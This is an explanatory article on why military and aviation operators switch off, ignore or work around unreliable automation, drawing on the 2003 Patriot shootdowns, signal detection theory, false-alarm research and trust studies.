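# Military crews who switch off or work around unreliable automation

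## What it means for a crew to disuse automation

In research on how people work with machines, disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Crews in air defence, military aviation and naval combat do this often enough that engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades. In 2003, after the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq, commanders had Patriot units drop their launchers to standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people what Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls a "second look".

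That account doesn't establish whether the machine was bad enough to justify the commanders' restraint of it. Answering that question requires some terms that are easy to confuse.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual scheme for describing how people deal with automation dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to engage or disengage the machine, so turning a system off counts as a kind of use, and the term implies no blame. Misuse is relying on automation too heavily, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which Parasuraman and Riley say is commonly caused by false alarms.

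Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the design. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an old design philosophy of this sort, "let the machine do it", in which designers give the machine every task it can perform and leave people with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. The remaining tasks may not form a job anyone can do well. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so a crew's refusal to use a system may stem from design decisions made years earlier.

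Disuse is harder to identify than it sounds, because the term implies a judgment that the crew should have relied on the automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) bases that judgment on a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid whenever doing so will maximise gains or minimise losses. Failing to rely on the aid in that situation is disuse. Two crews can therefore switch off the same system and only one of them commit disuse, depending on what the system would have done if left on. An experimenter knows this in a laboratory, but nobody can rerun a combat engagement with the system left on to find out.

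### Trust and the behaviour people take for trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Quite often circumstances don't allow it, because an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

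Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In everyday speech, a crew that doubts an unreliable radar also distrusts it, though by Lee and See's definitions that crew's trust is well calibrated. The everyday sense is needed to explain why a crew did something, because doubt can influence people whether or not it is justified.

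Trust can also be more or less specific. An operator might fully trust a radar's tracking but not trust the software that labels the tracks at all. When trust is less specific, one bad function can make operators distrust the whole system.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* provides two more terms for how people respond to warning systems. Compliance is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance is not acting or checking while the system is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to mean using automation at all.) *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of bags flagged by a diagnostic aid that the screener also judged not OK, and reliance as the share of bags cleared by the aid that the screener also passed.

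Compliance with a warning device and reliance on its silence can vary separately. A pilot who has stopped responding to a missile warning but searches the sky even when it is silent is low on both. A pilot who has stopped responding to the warning but still takes its silence to mean safety is low on compliance and high on reliance, and gets very little protection from the device.

### One track under manual, semi-automatic and automatic control

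Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a Patriot battery. The radar detects it and the system opens a track, its running record of the aircraft. Both steps are automatic in every mode.

The next step is to identify what the track is and whose it is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the evidence as the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Either an operator weighs this evidence and labels the track friend, unknown or hostile (manual identification), or the software assigns the label (automatic identification).

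The next decision is then whether to fire. Under fully manual control, people perform most or all of the steps themselves, from judging the track to launching the missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out and ranks the threatening tracks and prepares the engagement, but a person must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. Hawley notes that the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

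The last two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether because he is confused, busy with another track, or slow. In semi-automatic mode the battery holds fire, and an enemy may get through. In automatic mode it fires, and if the label was wrong, the target may be a friend. By choosing a mode, the crew therefore also chooses which of these mistakes its hesitation can cause.

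Engineers call the semi-automatic arrangement "in-the-loop" control and the automatic one "on-the-loop" or supervisory control. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a finer, ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the fifth level, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and its automatic mode fits the sixth, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Manual reversion is a move down such a scale, from an automatic mode to one in which people perform or authorise each step.

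Identifying a target and firing on it are separate functions, and many discussions of human control confuse them. A person can authorise every shot while relying on software to identify the targets. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart, divides similar functions among rules that the crew can activate one by one.

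### Five forms of disuse

A crew can switch a system off, choose a lower mode than the situation calls for, silence or ignore an alert, or work around a function.

Switching automation off is the bluntest form of disuse, because the crew loses the parts that worked along with the part that didn't. A crew loses less by choosing a lower mode. A Patriot crew that moves from automatic to semi-automatic keeps the radar picture and the software's ranking of threats, and takes back only the authority to fire. Hawley and colleagues describe switching to automatic as "trading" control to the computer, and the crew can take that control back at any time. Semi-automatic mode demands more attention, however, since somebody must approve each engagement. A crew can spend much the same attention without changing modes. Hawley warns of operators who supervise an automatic system so closely that they deny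 it the latitude it needs, which becomes serious when many missiles arrive together.

Silencing an alert and ignoring one look alike, and accounts of accidents often confuse them. Silencing an alarm removes the signal for everyone who depended on hearing it, possibly including the next watch, whereas a colleague may still act on an alarm that one crew member ignores. Silencing can also be good practice, since a pilot who has understood a warning and is dealing with the fault gains nothing from more noise. It becomes disuse only if the alarm would have given him further information. Ignoring is harder to detect because there may be no switch movement to record. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how it appears in experiments, where people respond more slowly or less often after frequent false alarms, a pattern known as the cry wolf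 phenomenon.

A workaround is an unofficial or improvised procedure for getting a job done despite a faulty system. The use of standby launchers in 2003 is better classed as a workaround than as a switch to a lower mode, because the engagement mode never changed. Hawley complains that automatic mode gave operators very few points at which to influence an engagement. The commanders created one by using the launcher's status setting, which nobody had designed for that purpose.

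### Telling distrust from other reasons

A crew may do any of these things while trusting the machine completely. The most obvious alternative explanation is that it was ordered to. After a second Patriot shootdown in 2003, of a US Navy F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything on their own, even in self-defence. A crew that thought the system infallible would still have held fire. Standing guidance can also explain a crew's choice of mode. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. In either period, a crew may have chosen its setting only because it was following instructions. Rules of engagement and weapon control orders affect crews' choices in the same way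 from day to day.

Orders to keep automation off can reflect doubts about its reliability. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic engagement logic too brittle for conventional air threats, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and this supported the case for keeping the mode off. In such cases, the doubt belongs to the people who wrote the guidance and should not be attributed to the operator following it.

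Maintenance is another reason a system may be off. It is easy to confuse with disuse because a system down for repair is plainly unreliable, but a crew cannot disuse a system that is unavailable. If technicians repair the system and the crew leaves it off because they expect it to fail again, the reason is distrust.

Ignorance can also affect how crews use automation. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, separate three errors. Operators may not recognise that both an automatic and a manual option are available, they may misjudge what each option is worth, or they may knowingly take the worse one. Distrust falls under the second, and is not an error if the machine really is poor. In the F-18 case, the problem was ignorance, not the officer's opinion of the system's reliability. He ordered the launchers back to ready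 as preparation, but either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order led straight to a launch.

Finally, a crew may believe there is nothing to defend against. In Lee and See's account, trust is relevant only when a person depends on the machine. A ship's crew that expects a quiet night may leave a defensive system on standby even if they think highly of it.

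Experiments give good reason not to infer why a crew switched off automation from the act alone. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that researchers define compliance and reliance purely by observable behaviour, without implying a psychological cause. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, where participants could accept or reject an automated adviser's advice, their rated trust and their compliance had a correlation of 0.45, so trust left nearly 80 percent of the variation in compliance unexplained. Some of that large remainder must be noise, since questionnaires measure trust only roughly. In another experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to explain in writing why they had bet on their own answers over those of an automated detector. Only 23 percent said they trusted the detector less than themselves. That figure is probably a minimum, because a student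 could distrust the detector but write down a different reason.

Whether someone obeys or ignores a warning also reveals little on its own, because people sometimes ignore reliable warnings and obey useless ones. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning cues in both the high-reliability and low-reliability conditions, though other studies have found that people do respond less to less reliable warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no valid information.

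A case counts as distrust only if there is evidence that doubt about the system's reliability caused the crew's choice. A complaint or log entry from before the incident is good evidence. So is a change of behaviour straight after a known failure, especially if the crew restricted only the function that had failed and kept using the rest. Testimony given after a disaster is weaker evidence, because a witness in trouble has every reason to blame the equipment. A bad maintenance record together with a switch in the off position is not enough, because it shows a motive but not that anyone acted on it. If an order or a mistaken belief about the mode would have produced the same result on its own, the case does not count as distrust.

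Putting the launchers on standby seems to have reflected doubt about the system's firing decisions, because the change came directly after a shootdown and affected only the system's ability to fire. But Hawley writes only that commanders "apparently" wanted the second look, and the doubt was theirs, whatever the crews thought. Whether the change was also disuse depends on what the launchers would have hit if they had stayed ready.

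## How false alarms teach operators to ignore warnings

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When threats are rare, even a warning system that catches nearly every threat and seldom mistakes a harmless object for one can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Operators can therefore come to doubt its alarms without misunderstanding the system.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

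Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for decisions based on noisy evidence. When a threat is present, a warning device either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When no threat is present, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

How often a warning device gives false alarms or misses threats depends on its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the device separates threats from everything else, and improving it takes a better sensor or better software. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the device sounds an alarm, and a designer can set it anywhere. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also produces more false alarms.

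Designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer a low alarm threshold, because a missed missile can sink a ship, while a false alarm takes up a few seconds of someone's time. That comparison is sensible for a single alarm, but it doesn't account for how several hundred false alarms affect the operator.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

A device's hit rate is the chance that it sounds if a threat is present. The operator needs to know the reverse, the chance that a threat is present if the device has sounded, which Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, calls the positive predictive value. The two can be very far apart. What connects them is the base rate, the share of all events that are real threats, through Bayes' theorem:

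Chance that an alarm is true = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a device flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 4.7 percent of the flagged tracks would be hostile.

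If 100 of 100,000 tracks are hostile, the device flags 99 of them, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. The operator hears 2,097 alarms, of which about one in 21 is true.

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.2 percent, raises the share of true alarms to 33 percent, which is a great improvement, but two alarms in three are still false. The effect on the hit rate depends on how the designer reduces false alarms. A better sensor could keep the hit rate at 99 percent. Raising the alarm threshold alone must lower it, to about 93 percent if the readings from hostile and harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal spread.

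| Per 100,000 tracks | True alarms | False alarms | Hostile tracks missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original device, 1 in 1,000 hostile | 99 | 1,998 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Better sensor, 0.2% false-alarm rate | 99 | 200 | 1 | 33% |
| Original sensor, higher threshold | 93 | 200 | 7 | 32% |
| Original device, 1 in 10 hostile | 9,900 | 1,800 | 100 | 85% |

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that detectors often have a low positive predictive value even when they are very sensitive and have very strict thresholds.

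The last row of the table shows the same device, with the same settings, in a war. Its alarms are now mostly true, whereas on quiet patrols nearly all of them were false. A crew that learned to ignore alarms on those patrols could still ignore them in the first hour of an attack, when doing so would be a serious mistake.

Although operators have good reason to doubt the original device's alarms, they have almost no reason to doubt it when it leaves a track unflagged. On a quiet patrol, only one of the 97,903 unflagged tracks is hostile.

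### Matching responses to reliability

In the laboratory, most people respond to unreliable alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of their subjects did this. The other 10 percent or so adopted an all-or-none strategy. According to Schuler, they ignored alarms that were true 25 percent of the time and obeyed those that were true 75 percent of the time.

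Matching, or responding to alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Responding to alarms only as often as they prove true does far more damage when true alarms are rare. One in 21 of the hostile-track device's alarms is true, so an operator who responded this way would act on only about one in 21 of the true ones. The device catches 99 of every 100 hostile tracks, but the operator would act on fewer than five of them.

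If he instead responds to every alarm when only one in 21 is true, he is better off only if missing a real threat is more than about 20 times as bad as responding needlessly. Taking a second look at the display easily meets that condition, but launching a missile at what is probably an airliner may well not. Experiments on alarms mostly involve responses with minor consequences, so their results apply better to checking a track than to firing on it.

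People also treat alarms differently when they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), who had participants run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Participants who couldn't check the alarms ignored many of the unreliable ones. Once the experimenters provided a way to check, participants ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. Participants began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

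### The effects on compliance and reliance

Under Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less believable but don't change what silence means. Misses make silence less believable instead, so they should reduce only reliance. An operator whose device gives many false alarms but never misses would therefore double-check each alarm, but wouldn't watch for the hazard while the device is silent.

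Early evidence only partly supported the idea that misses and false alarms have separate effects. In drone simulations at the University of Illinois, misses reduced only reliance (trusting the system when it is silent), but false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance (responding when an alarm sounds). Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms made them look more at the gauges the alarm was supposed to monitor. However, each pilot encountered only a few system errors, and the statistical evidence was weak.

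In a stronger test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for faults. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half with a fault. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had spoken alerts that were right on 60 percent of trials. In the false-alarm group, the aid caught all 40 faults but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. In the miss group, it never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

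Misses had the effect that Meyer's account predicts. Students in the miss group responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). But they didn't trust the aid's silence, and accepted it on only 5 percent of the trials where the aid had missed a fault. Watching the gauge made them somewhat less accurate on the joystick task.

False alarms harmed students' performance both after an alert and before one. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, while students with no aid noticed the same faults in 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93 percent of true alarms, so the false alarms mostly delayed compliance, presumably because students checked the gauge first. These students also controlled the joystick less well than the perfect-aid group before any alert had sounded, when they had no need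 to look at the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might damage reliance. False alarms are more conspicuous than misses, which people may notice late or never, so they could lower trust in the device as a whole. The number of interruptions may also have been disruptive. Or the students may have been looking at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. With alerts on 72 of the 80 trials, that would have been a reasonable habit that had little to do with distrusting silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students' decisions were slower, but slower decisions don't rule it out.

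Later studies haven't settled whether compliance and reliance are independent. Schuler lists *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, among the studies in which false alarms affected more than compliance, so Meyer's own later research counts against treating the two as fully separate.

False alarms are also not clearly the worse error. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a flight-like tracking task and alerts about nearby aircraft. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less but did better at the tracking task. False alarms can help a crew's other work if they lead the crew to stop responding to alerts, which frees attention, or harm it if they lead the crew to verify every alert, which takes attention away.

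Misses can also destroy trust quickly. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that Schuler recounts, people's unchecked compliance with alarms dropped by about a quarter only after the share of true alarms fell from 90 to 70 percent. Their unchecked reliance on silence dropped by as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 studies found no significant difference between sensitivity to false alarms and sensitivity to misses. The safest reading is that people respond to both kinds of error, and that the most consistent effect of false alarms is to reduce compliance.

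### The 70 percent estimate

The false-alarm group in the Illinois experiment detected faults less accurately and more slowly than students who had no aid, so they would have done better with the alert disconnected. In a 2007 synthesis, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70 percent figure. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt significantly and 0 if the difference wasn't significant, and gave a few more extreme results 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed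 zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

That figure is less precise than it looks, because the scoring ignores how large each effect was. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with effect sizes, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, close to the original figure, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. More worryingly, only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the Illinois gauge experiment. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

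The measure of reliability also causes difficulty because it is the share of all the device's judgments that are correct, including every harmless event it rightly leaves alone. The hostile-track device, whose alarms are true 4.7 percent of the time, is 98 percent reliable by that measure. A device that never sounded would be 99.9 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, software that predicts when aircraft will come too close. It exceeded the 65 percent mark when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had left unflagged as correct judgments, and fell short when they did not count them.

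This mattered less in the gauge experiment, because half the trials contained a fault. A missile warning system may never encounter a real missile, so knowing that it is "70 percent reliable" barely helps the crew decide whether to keep it on. The share of alarms that are true may not be a better guide, because Rein and colleagues found no statistically significant link between that share and how much an aid helped.

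In Schuler's meta-analysis, people tended to check alarms when fewer than about 70 percent were true, and to obey without checking when more were. For silences, the switch came at around 60 percent. The figure for alarms is close to Wickens and Dixon's, though theirs measures something else. Schuler takes this agreement as a sign that people check about when they should, but the data on checking alarms come from only three articles, so it could easily be a coincidence.

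### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best field evidence suggests the opposite of the laboratory findings. US air traffic controllers use a system called Conflict Alert, which projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead and flashes the labels of two aircraft if they are going to pass too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied the aircraft tracks around 495 real alerts to see how controllers had responded.

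Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often turned an aircraft before the alert appeared. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and adds that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close.

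This may be because controllers, unlike the laboratory subjects, watch the same aircraft that the software tracks. An alert usually concerns a pair they already know about, and they can see at a glance whether to act. Someone who can tell which alarms are true can respond to those and has no reason to ignore a fixed share of all alarms. In the chemical plant experiments, too, participants who could check an alarm mostly stopped ignoring alarms.

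A false conflict alert may also be much less annoying than a false alarm in an experiment. An alert counts as false if the two aircraft pass just outside the legal minimum separation of five nautical miles, but Rein and colleagues point out that many controllers would have been watching that pair anyway. Such alerts give a controller little reason to think the software is broken.

Every centre in the study had a substantial share of false alerts, so none could serve as a baseline. If all the controllers had become somewhat slower to respond, comparing centres might not have revealed it. Also, a controller who acts before the alert isn't depending on it, so his record can't show what he would do if the alert were his only warning.

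A rate of 45 percent is not especially high. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisance alerts. Because they based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, it can't also be used to test whether controllers ignore alerts they should heed. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a more extreme case, a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so controllers had only two chances to see a correct alert.

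Being able to check alarms for themselves seems to have protected the American controllers, but military crews often can't do this. A pilot usually can't see the missile that a warning receiver indicates, and an air defence operator can see a track on the display but not whose aircraft it is. Crews may also have only seconds to check while handling several other tasks. Their situation is closer to that of the overloaded participants in the chemical plant, which makes it easier to understand why a crew might mute an alarm, as happened aboard the frigate USS Stark.

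Wickens and colleagues found that even the controllers complied less with alerts when a conflict between two aircraft was hard to visualise, and so hard to check. In those cases they also relied more on the system to find the conflict, and this combination gives an operator the least protection.

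## How operators choose between the machine and their own judgement

An operator who doubts a machine still has to decide whether he would do better without it. Lee and Moray, who studied this choice at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s, proposed that people take over from an automatic controller when their confidence in doing the job by hand exceeds their trust in the controller, and leave it on when they trust it more.

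Whether operators use automation depends on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the machine. Two pilots may have the same low opinion of an autopilot, but the one who has flown by hand all week switches it off, while the one who hasn't done so for a year leaves it on. Operators can therefore reject automation as easily by overrating themselves as by underrating the machine. A crew might even stop using a system that hasn't got worse, because training has made them more confident in themselves.

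### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's participants ran a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which has to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it. The plant had three automatic controllers, and participants could switch any of them to manual. They rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. The experimenters introduced faults, some brief and some continuous, and recorded how much each person used the controllers.

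Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with this plant. In the first, a fault's effect on trust spread over several trials. In the second, Lee modelled how people's use of the controllers changed from trial to trial. In simplified form, the model is:

Automatic use in this trial = a × automatic use in the previous trial + b × (trust − self-confidence) + the operator's own bias

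The first term makes behaviour lag behind a fault. Suppose a is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust enough to cut automatic use by 20 percentage points straight away. If trust stays low, use will be down by 32 points in the second trial, 39 in the third and eventually 50. The same lag means a crew could keep working by hand for some time after technicians have fixed the machine.

The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much people used the three controllers. Those figures overstate the importance of trust, because the model also includes each person's previous use and bias. Someone who ran a pump by hand in the last trial will probably do so again in the next, regardless of what they think of the controller. The model also fit the data from a third experiment with different faults, in which people's biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

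In Lee's fourth experiment, people more often checked the controllers they didn't trust. Leaving a doubted machine on therefore takes attention, which an operator may prefer to use for doing the job himself.

In experiments with a similar simulated plant, operators based their trust in a controller mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

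Faults in automation can also change how people rate their own ability. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, gave air traffic controllers automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation was imperfect, the controllers performed worse than when it was reliable, but they felt more confident that they could manage without it. A faulty aid may therefore push operators towards manual control both by lowering their trust in the machine and by making their own performance seem better in comparison.

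### Students who bet against a better detector

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues at Cameron University in Oklahoma produced the best-known evidence that people reject aids that outperform them. Students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, as did an automated detector. In one experiment, students staked a small reward on either their own answers or the detector's and had to explain their choice. Even when feedback showed the detector had made about half as many errors as they had, roughly four in five bet on themselves.

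This is disuse by Dzindolet's standard of a rational decision maker, because the students knew the scores and chose the option likely to pay less.

Dzindolet and colleagues think that people start out expecting automation to be almost perfect. An error contradicts that expectation, so they notice and remember it, whereas they expect occasional lapses from themselves. The results in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) fit this explanation. Students at first considered an automated detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions of it.

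Some errors harm trust more than others. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues cite a suggestion by Madhavan and Wiegmann that trust suffers when an aid gets an easy target wrong. A student who can easily see a soldier will think badly of a detector that misses him, even though it may be finding soldiers the student can't see.

Without feedback, a person can also greatly overestimate the machine's errors. Suppose a student is wrong on 10 percent of 200 slides, a detector is wrong on 5 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 28 slides, and the detector will be right about 19 of those. A student who always trusts his own judgement will blame the detector for all 28 and put its error rate at 14 percent instead of 5. A radar operator who never learns what a departed track really was could easily make the same mistake.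 This mistake can't be the whole explanation, though, since the students who bet on themselves had seen the scores.

In the 2003 experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues also told some students why the detector might err. For example, it could mistake a shadow or a shrub for a person because it looked for human shapes. Students who knew this trusted the detector and relied on it more, even when its performance didn't warrant it. The explanation made them more willing to excuse errors but didn't help them judge how many to expect. Explaining to a crew why their system fails may therefore persuade them to use a good system they had been neglecting, but it may also lead them to rely too much on a bad one.

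### Aids for identifying and choosing targets

Telling people how often an aid is right might work better than telling them why it is sometimes wrong. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested this with a simulated rifle aid that works like identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. If a target doesn't answer its query, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken.

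Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at targets, both with and without the aid. In one condition, 67 percent of the "unknown" targets were hostile, and in another 80 percent were. The experimenters told half the participants these figures and left the rest to work them out from experience.

Someone who relies sensibly on this aid should be more willing to shoot at an "unknown" when 80 percent of them are hostile than when fewer are. Wang and colleagues measured this willingness as response bias, the human equivalent of a warning device's threshold. Participants who knew the figures adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who didn't. Even a shooter who adjusts well faces a serious problem, because at that rate one "unknown" in five is not an enemy.

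People's beliefs about the aid's reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it, but their trust in it correlated with both. This fits Lee and See's account, in which beliefs affect behaviour through trust, but a sample of 24 people is too small to rule out a direct link between belief and reliance.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, found behaviour closer to over-reliance than to disuse. Eighteen participants had to choose quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One form of aid only organised the relevant information, while three others also recommended engagements. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

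Participants made decisions significantly faster with reliable support than they did manually. When the aids were wrong, they made worse decisions. At 80 percent reliability, wrong recommendations harmed decisions more than wrong information did, whereas at 60 percent both kinds of aid harmed them. Participants seem to have followed the recommendations too readily, especially when the aid had usually been right.

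It seems odd that students looking for a soldier refused good advice while participants choosing targets accepted bad advice. One plausible reason is that a student forms an opinion as soon as he glances at a slide, whereas someone comparing several possible engagements under time pressure sees the recommendation before he has formed one. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What else tips the choice

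An aid can also take more work than it saves. Hawley (1994), drawing on work by Kirlik, points out in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* that an aid that takes over one task creates others, because the operator must at least program, engage and disengage it.

A heavy workload can either increase or decrease people's reliance on automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, describe earlier studies in which busy people handed more work to automation, and others in which they took work back because they felt exposed or less in control.

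Experience doesn't have a simple effect either. Hawley warns that operators who rarely control a system by hand lose the skill to do so. Lee and Moray's account implies that these operators will rely more on the automation if their confidence falls with their skill. If their confidence doesn't fall, they may take over a job they can no longer do. Professionals are not necessarily more sceptical of automation than novices. Parasuraman and Riley describe an experiment in which airline pilots used automation more than students did on the same task, and were more likely to leave it on after it had failed.

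People who must answer for their decisions tend to check the machine more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Accountability might also encourage disuse, if a crew expects more blame for one kind of error than another. An officer who would face an inquiry for shooting down an airliner has a reason to make the firing decision himself, even if the software is more accurate.

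Predictable faults are easier to manage because an operator can take over in just the conditions that cause them. Lee and See note that a fault whose size varies can lower trust more than a larger, constant one. For example, a radar that misplaces tracks by a different distance each time is much harder to use than one that is always off by the same distance.

### Serving aviators and drone operators

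Dzindolet's participants were students working for small coupon rewards, with no lives at risk. They had no training on the detector, no crewmates and no orders. Higher stakes could make people more careful to choose the better option or more determined to keep control themselves, and experiments with such small rewards can't show which. The students also spent only an hour viewing slides, while military crews can spend years working with a system's faults.

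Ranes and colleagues ran one of the few comparable experiments with serving personnel. Seventeen US Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute sessions of a simulation in which they managed four tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half the sessions and 90 percent reliable in the others.

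How much the aviators used the automation depended on the task. They handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Neither their general willingness to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each session predicted how much they used it, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability.

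The experiment did not closely test Lee and Moray's account, although the result appears to count against it. Ranes and colleagues measured the aviators' trust in automation but not their confidence in working by hand, so they could not compare the two. The difference in reliability may also have been hard to notice in five minutes, or, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, 70 percent reliability may have been good enough. With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

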